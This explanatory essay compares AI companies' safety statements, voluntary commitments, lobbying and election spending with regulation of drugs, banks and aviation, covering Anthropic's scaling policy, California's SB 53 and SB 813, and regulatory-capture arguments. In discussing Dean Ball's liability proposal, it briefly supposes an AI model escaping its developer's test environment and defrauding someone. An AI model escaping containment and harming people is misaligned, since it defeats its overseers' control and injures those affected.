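# AI companies' safety statements, lobbying and voluntary commitments, compared with drugs, banking and aviation

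## Safety statements, lobbying and voluntary commitments explained

Companies that build advanced AI systems talk publicly about safety, sign promises about it, and try to influence the laws that could make it compulsory. In autumn 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), did all three. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), he signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House on OpenAI's behalf. He and his wife Anna had also given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules which "unduly constrain or delay AI development". By October the group was spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress.

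OpenAI says the donation was personal. Its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It added that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future and that no outside group spoke for the company. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes how separate the two are. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up Leading the Future, and the director of an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, wrote in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denies receiving OpenAI money. The text message is weak evidence, since the director may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans. Lehane's early role is better established,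 because OpenAI confirms it and says only that he is not currently involved.

Even if the money had come from OpenAI, the contradiction would not be clear-cut. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI, and it and Build American AI have campaigned for pre-emption, a federal law that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. A person can want binding federal safety rules but no state ones, and can sincerely promise to do something while opposing a law that would force everyone to do it.

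### Public statements, commitments and lobbying

A safety statement is anything a company says publicly about the risks of its products or the care it takes with them. One statement can have several audiences. OpenAI's post about Leading the Future was addressed to the general public, but Transformer reports that it followed a tense meeting at which employees had pressed Lehane on the subject, and one researcher was pleased that staff could now show it to congressional aides. Companies are mostly not required by law to make such statements, though general laws against deceiving consumers and investors apply to them. Securities law penalises a company for misleading investors in a prospectus, so lawyers check each sentence there more carefully than they would check a conference speech. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions that the leaked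 share prospectus of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

A voluntary commitment is a company's published promise to do something that no law required at the time. Many of these promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies set out the precautions they will take if a model has certain capabilities. Companies direct their commitments at governments as much as at the public, because a government that trusts a promise has less reason to legislate.

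Lobbying is a direct attempt by a company, or a trade association it belongs to, to influence legislators or officials. A policy position is what the company or association asks for on a specific bill or rule. In the United States the constitution protects the right to petition the government, so the law mostly requires disclosure rather than restricting lobbying itself. Trade associations do much of the lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that groups such as NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against a bill in New York's legislature on the most advanced AI models. An association lets its members oppose a bill without doing so in their own names. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 91 lobbyists working on AI for the U.S. Chamber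 of Commerce in 2025, more than for any single company.

Election spending belongs beside lobbying because it helps decide who the legislators are, although it is aimed first at voters and US law treats it separately. The rules depend on the type of organization. Anthropic set up an ordinary political action committee (PAC) in April 2026, which may give money to candidates. Its money comes from employees, who may each give at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A super PAC may not give money to candidates, but it can take unlimited sums, including from corporations, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. It must report its donors to the commission. A nonprofit such as Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors.

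### What disclosure rules reveal about lobbying

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists to register with Congress and report every quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The threshold for an outside firm is $3,500 in income from the client.

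A company has to register only if it meets both tests, the one about people and the one about money. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One spends 15 percent of her time on lobbying and talks to officials, while the other spends 25 percent and talks to none. Neither is a lobbyist under the definition, so the firm need not register, whatever the client pays. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) compares companies' public stances with their lobbying and donations, and finds that 78 percent of its sample filed at least one lobbying report between 2008 and 2025. It infers that the remaining companies spent no more than the thresholds. That inference is slightly too strong, because a company could spend more through people who each don't meet the definition of a lobbyist.

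A quarterly lobbying report lists the client, the lobbyists, the issues and bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and the money, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Lobbyists do not have to disclose whether they were for or against a bill, or which officials they met. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier examines a report from late 2024 on $60,000 that Microsoft paid to an outside firm. One entry combines AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, so a reader cannot tell how much of the effort went to each. *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), by the New York watchdog group Reinvent Albany, notes that Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require lobbyists to disclose their position, while New York, like Congress, does not.

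The federal totals also leave out a good deal of money:

- **State lobbying and appeals to the public.** A company that reports under the Act's own definitions leaves both out. If it hires a firm to plan a campaign urging citizens to call their representatives, it counts the planning and omits the advertising. A company may instead choose the tax code's definitions, which include both, so two companies' totals may not measure the same thing.
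- **Trade associations.** A company must add the lobbying share of its membership dues to its own total, where it disappears into a single figure. The association generally has to name a member only if that member gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the lobbying and takes an active part in directing it.
- **Election spending.** Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined federal lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026. The Brockmans' gift to one super PAC was more than three times that.

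Within these limits, the reports are fairly reliable. The Government Accountability Office audits a sample for Congress every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports. About 22 percent may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' earlier government jobs. The audit covers only filed reports, so it cannot measure how many people lobby without registering.

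The European Parliament, Council and Commission jointly run a Transparency Register, where organisations estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a band and list the EU proposals they try to influence. Commissioners and senior officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists, so the European system often shows who met whom, which the American reports do not. Organisations do not have to say whether they support a proposal, so researchers have to find and read their position papers to learn this. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) compared lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches. It also notes that registration is voluntary for several kinds of group, including the public authorities of non-EU countries.

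### From promise to law

Self-regulation means rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself. Rules range gradually from promises to laws, and they differ mainly in who can change the text and the consequences of a breach.

| Form | Who writes it | Who can change it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral promise | The company | The company, at any time | Reputation |
| Industry code | Companies together, usually through an association | The members | Reputation; sometimes a fine or expulsion from the association |
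| Government-brokered pledge | Officials and companies | The parties; a signatory can also walk away | Reputation, and a government more inclined to legislate |
| Law | A legislature or regulator | The legislature or regulator | Fines, court orders, loss of permission to sell |

In its June post, OpenAI unilaterally promised to be open about any change in its approach to political donations. The American drug industry has an industry code on how salespeople may treat doctors. Government-brokered pledges in AI go back to July 2023, when seven companies made commitments to the Biden administration. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted then that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial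 Intelligence Companies* (2023) followed in September.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Brockman signed in September 2026, is also of this type. Its text goes further, asking for a third-party audit, in which an outside body with access to the evidence checks a company's claims. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. It could still lead to an industry code and legislation, because its signatories agreed to develop industry standards together and the text allows for later laws built on them.

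A law can also make a company's promises enforceable without changing their content. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still decides most of what goes into its framework, but the state can now seek penalties if the company doesn't follow it.

### What regulation means for drugs, banks and aircraft

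Before selling a drug, a company must prove to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, that it is safe and effective for a particular use. The company must run trials, usually in several stages with growing numbers of patients, and submit the results to the regulator, whose scientists decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The approval covers that particular use and the wording of the label. After approval, the company must keep reporting side effects, and the regulator can add warnings or have the drug withdrawn.

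Bank regulators regulate the institution, mainly through capital rules and supervision, and seldom approve individual products. Capital is roughly the shareholders' own money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The international Basel III standards set the minimum of the highest-quality capital at 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent. Under risk weighting, a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs $4.5 billion of this capital, or $7 billion with the buffer. Supervisors read the bank's internal files, question its managers and can order changes, and much of this is confidential.

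The central step in approving an aircraft is certifying its design. The manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that a new type meets detailed safety standards, and the regulator then issues a type certificate. Factories, individual planes and significant design changes also need their own approvals. No regulator has enough engineers to check every part, so the US Federal Aviation Administration uses delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff approve parts of its product.

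People who write about AI policy compare AI with drugs, banking and aviation because customers in these industries cannot judge the safety of what they buy, sellers hold most of the evidence, and a failure can hurt many people. Each industry also suggests a different approach to regulating AI. Regulators could check a model before its release, as they do with drugs, or supervise the developer continuously, as they do with banks. Aviation shows how a regulator can work when the manufacturer knows more about the product than the regulator does. Regulators in all three sectors depend on industry knowledge, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

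The comparison has limits. Unlike an approved drug, which is a fixed substance with a defined use, a general-purpose AI model may be changed by its developer after release, and its users keep finding new uses for it. Drug companies, banks and aircraft makers now make promises in addition to their legal obligations, while most AI commitments were made before any binding AI law existed.

### Contradictions, broken promises and changed promises

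Critics often use "hypocrisy" for three failures that require different evidence. In the first, a company says one thing and lobbies for another. To show this, a critic needs a safety statement and a conflicting policy position from the same company on the same subject. The two can conflict even if the company has kept all its promises. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* reports that in May 2026 Build American AI, a group linked to a donation by OpenAI's president, Brockman, backed an Illinois AI bill but criticised its requirement for third-party audits. Four months later, Brockman promised in the White House accord to work with independent auditors. If OpenAI hires the auditors, it will have kept that promise, whatever the group thinks of compulsory audits.

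Lobbying records do not help show that a company broke a promise. For that, a critic needs a promise specific enough to break and an act, or a failure to act, that breaks it. A statement that a company takes safety seriously is too vague for anyone to show a violation. If the company promises to run a test before every release, a critic can show that it broke the promise, provided outsiders can find out whether the test took place.

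Openly changing a promise differs from both keeping and breaking it, as OpenAI's pledge on political donations shows. If the company gave money to a super PAC and announced the gift, it would change its practice but keep its promise to be open about the change. If it gave the money secretly, it would break the promise. If it first announced that it would no longer disclose such gifts, it would withdraw the promise publicly, and people could argue about whether that was acceptable. Companies have fair reasons to revise commitments, especially technical ones that new evidence has made outdated. But a promise that a company can rewrite at will constrains it only weakly, and a legislator who shelved a bill because of the original wording has lost time even if the company announces the change promptly.

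## The view that voluntary commitments improve safety and prepare the way for law

In November 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's new safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, called such policies a prototype for regulation and said they were no substitute for it. He hoped companies would improve on each other's frameworks and governments would then turn the best parts into compulsory testing and auditing.

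President Trump also favours voluntary commitments. After the White House accord in September 2026, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. He regards unbridled development as the key to beating China in AI. Unlike Amodei, who sees voluntary commitments as a step towards law, Trump sees them mostly as a reason to do without it. The accord is compatible with both views because it allows for later laws but does not require them.

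### Knowledge and speed

Both men can argue that developers know the technology best. Amodei said that AI improves at a fairly predictable rate overall, but that nobody can predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill, such as helping to build a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might suddenly be able to fire a rocket boost. Anthropic's solution was a set of if-then commitments. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not release it or train a more powerful one until it had put the specified safeguards in place. It would test for those capabilities regularly as it scaled up its models.

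Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept much of this argument. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators, who have limited expertise and information, are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. But they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They therefore recommend requiring companies by law to follow broad safety principles from the start, under close oversight, with regulators adding more specific rules as they learn. Developers' greater knowledge is thus a good reason to let them work out the details, but it gives little support for leaving them without legal duties.

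Developers have also turned out to know less than the if-then scheme required. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it admitted that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

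One argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can revise promises faster than legislatures can revise statutes. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that many proposed legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and by 2 April the company had published version 3.1 with a clearer definition of one threshold (Anthropic, 2026). By contrast, California's legislature considered SB 813, a bill on outside verification of AI systems, in 2025 and passed it in 2026, and the responsible state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

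A company can use the same freedom to weaken a promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed language implying that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic thought that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. The old policy also discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to prefer an honest revision to a commitment that the company would not follow.

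That is a fair defence of the revision, but it weakens the case for the original promise. An escape clause in Anthropic's policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, acknowledges in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily think Anthropic had made a stronger commitment than it had. If legislators thought so too, they would have overestimated how much the promise protected the public.

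### How a public promise can bind a company

Employees, customers and investors can hold a company to a published promise. Amodei wanted teams at Anthropic to know that missing a safety deadline would affect the company's ability to train models and ship products. He spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on Anthropic's safety policy for three months, partly as a signal to staff. The board adopted the policy as a formal directive. One officer checks compliance and reports to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company.

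Anthropic says it developed better classifiers, which are automated filters that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers, because of the policy. It introduced the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, and it might have built the filters anyway. But it published the requirement well before it had models that needed them, which makes the claim more plausible.

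Employees can also put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did before the company published its June statement on political money. This works only if they can speak without losing their jobs. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and that fear and unclear rules were hindering safety work. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

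There is more theory than evidence about how customers and investors influence AI companies' safety. Ball expects AI companies to rely heavily on their reputations when selling to large firms, especially in regulated industries, so a safety certificate might matter more to them than a fine. Some critics suspected that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development in September 2026 partly to please investors before their companies' share listings. If the critics are right, executives believe that investors care about safety. But investors would then be rewarding companies for sounding careful, and would still need a way to find out whether a company was careful. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, the penalty Williams and Freund describe was a loss of trust among some observers.

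### From company framework to legal duty

The best evidence for Amodei's view is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic that have now published one.

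Legislators then made the practice compulsory in California with SB 53 in 2025 and in New York with the RAISE Act. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as enacted. A code of practice explains what the EU's AI Act requires for the most capable models, including a framework for managing severe risks.

Anthropic says that its policy helped to inform these laws, and Williams and Freund call the company frameworks a foundation for the laws. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the laws support the claim. No company had published such a framework before September 2023, and two years later California law required one. Legislators had learned from the voluntary frameworks that companies could write them and roughly what they should contain.

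The laws copied the form of the frameworks more than their content. They require a developer to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but they do not make Anthropic's thresholds or its implied promise to pause binding on everyone. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. A company that keeps two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where it is freer to change them.

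The next step would be a federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, which Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Amodei went further that month in an essay, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), that called for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. In 2024 Anthropic had said that it was not yet obvious which standards compulsory testing should use, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype. Amodei's essay is consistent with the hope he expressed in 2023 that governments would build on the prototype.

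Anthropic admits that this has gone more slowly than it hoped. It had expected that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were ambiguous, which weakened its case for wider action, and by February 2026 safety had gained little traction in federal politics. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

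### Dean Ball's proposal for private governance

Most voluntary commitments offer a company little beyond a better reputation, but Ball's proposal would protect it from lawsuits. He wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that later sponsored SB 813, and took much of the idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures struggle to translate their aims into technical requirements quickly, but that if industry writes the standards instead, private companies make choices about values that democratically accountable bodies should make. Under their plan, governments would license private regulators and hold them to public safety goals. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, whereas joining would be voluntary under Ball's proposal.

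In Ball's version, a legislature creates a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses several private bodies, each of which must show that it is technically competent and independent of the industry. Each body writes its own safety and security standards. A developer that wants a certificate chooses one of the bodies, which then audits it once a year. Ball wants oversight to cover the whole company, including its internal processes and the models that only its own staff use, because individual models change too often to be a stable basis for regulation.

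A certified developer is protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, when a user causes harm by misusing its model. If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the company. The company would remain liable if the model instead escaped from the company's test environment and committed the fraud. It would also lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection does not extend to other laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws.

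Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when a caller commits fraud. He also worries that, without liability protection for certified developers, judges and juries who lack technical expertise would write the first real AI safety standards through individual lawsuits. But he is willing to limit that protection. It might apply in full only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. *Putting Private Governance into Action*, a post on his blog Hyperdimensional, describes a broader version that covered all tort liability in the state.

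Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission would audit the certifiers and could revoke the licence of any that behaved negligently, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection. If companies A and B both chose a lax certifier and B's model caused a disaster, A could lose its protection because of B's failure. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff come from the AI industry and making them sell their shares in AI companies.

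A commission might hesitate to use this penalty when it matters most. There are only a few leading developers, so one body might certify most of them, and revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Governments hesitate to let a very large bank fail for similar reasons.

Ball prefers this arrangement to a single government regulator partly because he fears that AI companies or other interest groups could capture the regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lobby one powerful agency to slow down products that threaten their work. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips and is short of money and modern computers despite support from both parties.

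Critics object to both halves of the bargain. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes instead requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a risk. An essay in The Dispatch argues that the scheme discourages lawmakers from improving liability law, because it works only if the threat of lawsuits is strong enough to make companies join. It adds that governments would have less reason to build their own expertise.

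California has now dropped the main incentive. According to the law firm Pillsbury, SB 813 as first proposed would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. It stalled in 2025, and Fathom told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would change the legal protection. The law Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. It therefore won't test Ball's claim that protection from lawsuits would persuade developers to accept stricter oversight. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and verifiers may take money from the companies they assess as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

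### Easy promises and industry templates

Critics of voluntary commitments often say that companies promise only what they already do. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary on the White House accord, claims that all six signatories already had the internal controls, checking teams, outside auditors and board oversight that the accord asks for. This seems slightly overstated, because soon after the signing OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. But the accord asked for little that was new. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, pointed out that it lacked the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the Biden-era commitments had included.

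Anthropic's 2023 policy is a better example for the defenders. Amodei said at the time that meeting the next level of safeguards would require research breakthroughs, so the policy promised more than the company could already do. Anthropic later introduced those safeguards at what it called a reasonable cost, but then turned several commitments that were more expensive into recommendations for the whole industry. Promises can therefore push a company beyond its current practice, but competition limits how far. Even a promise to continue an existing practice has some value, because outsiders will notice if the company announces it is stopping.

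The other common objection is that a template written by industry narrows the law that follows. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed their own safety protocols. The final law has no such requirement. The California Assembly Committee's analysis suggests that audit requirements keep failing in the state because auditors have no agreed standards, a point it takes from a trade associations' letter opposing another audit bill. The lack of standards is a problem, but the industry's objection also left companies with a duty much closer to what they already did.

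Later proposals have gone beyond the template. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens AI Central's argument that laws based on the companies' own practices would mainly burden smaller rivals. However, the Illinois auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, which largely means following a framework that the developer wrote. Under a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed verifiers would also judge whether the framework itself is adequate.

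## The view that safety messaging serves to delay or shape regulation

Company safety frameworks became the model for AI laws in California and New York. Amodei had hoped for this, but critics suspect that companies talk about safety to get laws that suit them. The critics disagree about which laws those are. Some make the entrenchment argument, that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Others make the deflection argument, that companies advertise their own precautions so that strict rules seem unnecessary. A company can hardly seek strict rules and resist them over the same bill.

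Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has made both accusations. Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he called warnings of catastrophe mostly a diversion. He thought the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote, and that the companies issuing the warnings owned the tools with that influence. ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026) reports that in October he said some large companies may have an incentive to stress the risks because this favours conditions that limit competition. The two accusations are compatible if companies want strict rules about future catastrophes and light rules about the products they sell now, but a critic who believes this needs evidence that they want both.

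### Regulatory capture

The entrenchment argument goes back to the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In Stigler's model, established companies use the regulator to keep out new competitors or to hold up prices. Dickinson, a law professor, explains their success with the economist Mancur Olson's point that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups with little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers one dollar and brings a single company $100 million. No customer will spend a day fighting the rule, but the company can afford to spend millions defending it.

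Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column in a conservative outlet, cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. The example fits Stigler's theory well but is a weaker precedent for AI safety law, because the board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. A regulator with power only over safety cannot reject a new company on the ground that the market already has enough.

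Later scholars broadened the theory. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and is against the public interest. A bad law that companies did not influence is not capture, and neither is a good law that they lobbied for. Under this definition, capture can produce rules that are too strict or too weak, so the term covers both the entrenchment and deflection arguments.

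The remedy depends on the choice of model. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any new AI law in their favour, and would rather leave most problems to long-standing general laws, such as those on fraud and compensation for harm. But an industry may also benefit from no new rules. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, better access to policymaking for civil society, and research funding that does not come from companies.

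### The entrenchment argument

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*). The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that the leading AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks and access badges in their offices. He also wanted Congress to require third-party audits, and the government to enable talks between the companies, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to the same arrangement for evaluators.

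In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He argued that the two companies set the pace for the whole industry and could do so without anyone's permission, a cartel, or evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He said that if they demanded their preferred regulations first, he would regard it as "another bid for regulatory capture".

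Sacks has a point that a company can act on its own fears before a law requires it to. But if one of the two companies he says set the frontier slows down alone, it loses customers to the other, and competition law may forbid them from agreeing to slow down together. Sacks suggested such an agreement, on not building superintelligence, in the same post in which he accused them of wanting a cartel. The next day he said in an interview that China would race ahead if "we" paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. It is hard to see how the two companies could slow down without running that risk.

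The entrenchment argument relies on audits costing large and small companies roughly the same, which makes them a heavier burden for small ones. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Townhall contrasts this with product liability, whose cost to a company grows with the harm its products do, and notes that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability.

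An exemption for small companies, like the one in Illinois for those with revenue below $500 million, weakens this mechanism considerably. Above that threshold, the same audit would cost at most 1 percent of revenue. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most at risk because its open models are free to download. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and can easily pay for audits. Rules could still hurt it, for instance by making developers responsible for what users do with a model after downloading it. Rules on open models would therefore be better evidence for the critics' case about Meta than high compliance costs.

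Townhall also points out that two of Anthropic's early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund AI safety groups, and infers that Anthropic's owners are paying for the campaign to regulate it. But people who worry about AI might both invest in a company with a reputation for caution and donate to safety groups.

Those who accuse others of regulatory capture may have interests of their own, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations for this reason. In 2023 Mensch wrote that voluntary commitments had little value and that he supported strict product-safety laws for AI applications, but he opposed EU rules on the general models underlying those applications, according to FrenchWeb's *Arthur MENSCH, CEO de MISTRAL.AI répond à la polémique*. Mistral, his company, makes such models. Independently of each other, two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues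 interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied to exempt it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. Mensch may still be right about the American companies, but he is not a disinterested source.

### The deflection argument

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use protective technology itself to influence the law. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks and copyright. Companies can avoid a law by designing their technology so that the law does not seem to apply, or they can change what the law will be.

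Encryption can help a company avoid a law. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used it to work out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought something in a shop. The encryption prevented each company from seeing the other's customer records, and Google argued that no identifiable information had changed hands. But the encryption also let the companies combine data in a way that privacy laws might otherwise have restricted.

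Safety frameworks and model tests can help a company shape the law. In their frameworks, companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs more safeguards, but when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies call the science of testing immature. OpenAI made this point to the US government in 2023. In 2024, Amodei wrote about a Californian bill that the young science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then help to pay for research to improve the tests, which gives the voluntary system more scientific authority while binding rules are delayed.

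The two claims about testing do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can replace a bad test faster than a legislature can correct a statute. Anthropic's later admission that its thresholds were ambiguous also suggests that it was right about the state of the science. But tests that are too uncertain to write into law are also too uncertain for the public to rely on a company's promise to act on them. Some laws also do not depend on mature tests. Legislators can require companies to report accidents, or protect employees who report dangers, without knowing how to measure whether a model could help build a weapon.

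Yew and Judge argue that a safeguard can work and still discourage regulation. They do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people or that companies describe them dishonestly. This makes their argument easier to accept than the usual charge of hypocrisy, but harder to test, because an honest company and a cynical one could publish the same framework. Their best evidence is what companies told governments, because it connects the safety work to a request for lighter rules.

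### Channels of influence

Wei and colleagues asked policy experts how companies influence American AI policy. They held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories.

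| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Publishing a safety framework that becomes the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic influence | 10 | Funding laboratories that need computing power |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses |

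Agenda-setting happens before there is a bill to lobby on. A company may offer legislators a workshop on the main risks of AI, and so help decide which risks they consider. It may also move the discussion to technical details. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics far better than any critic and can always produce more.

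Companies can influence academic debate by giving money, computing power or seats on advisory boards to researchers who already agree with them. Those researchers remain sincere, but they can publish more and attract more attention than colleagues with other views.

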